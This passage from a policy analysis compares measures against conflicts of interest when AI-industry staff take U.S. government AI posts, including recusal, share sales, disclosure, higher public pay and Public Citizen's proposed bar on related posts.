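Several weaker measures would each address part of Dardari's argument. The last one in the table comes from Public Citizen, which asked Biden for an executive order to keep people from industry out of posts related to the interests of their former employers or clients.

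| Measure | Worry it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recusal | Favoring a former employer in a contract or case | General AI policy |
| Sale of shares | Personal profit from official decisions | Old loyalties and hopes of a future job |
| Longer bans after leaving government | Favoring a future employer | Old loyalties |
| Disclosure | Hidden ties | The ties themselves |
| Better pay for public experts | Dependence on the industry for knowledge | Conflicts among people already hired from it |
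| Bar on related posts | Old loyalties in the jobs where they matter most | Influence from other posts |

Recusal works only if officials comply. Warren and other lawmakers wrote to 16 inspectors general, worried that former lobbyists in the Trump administration had worked on matters involving recent clients despite the one-year rule. Recusal is also impractical for some jobs, such as a president's chief AI adviser, who could do very little of the work while staying out of everything that affected OpenAI.

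The Institute for Law & AI warns that rules forcing officials to sell shares or restricting their later work can put off people who would serve only briefly. These rules should be less of an obstacle for someone who takes a senior post for four years.

Disclosure is the least demanding measure. In January 2021, the Revolving Door Project and other groups called on Biden to make his nominees disclose detailed records of their consulting for businesses and foreign governments (Common Dreams, 2021). This would help journalists and senators spot conflicts of interest, but someone would still have to act on them.

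Higher pay would address the shortage directly. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) calls federal wages for AI jobs uncompetitive and recommends raising them. Brookings also recommends more support for technical staff. But the Institute for Law & AI thinks it would be too expensive to keep hundreds of specialists on salaries that compete with the private sector. Both it and the America First Policy Institute also propose a reserve of outside experts whom agencies could call on when needed. That would help in an emergency, but reservists who kept their jobs at AI companies would have a more immediate conflict of interest than a former employee.

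Only Public Citizen's proposal addresses the worry about old loyalties without barring people from all senior posts. It covers AI policy and procurement, where Dardari's argument is strongest, and would apply equally to an OpenAI executive who had never worked for Biden. Dwyer could still run the construction program at the Transportation Department, as long as it didn't affect OpenAI's business.
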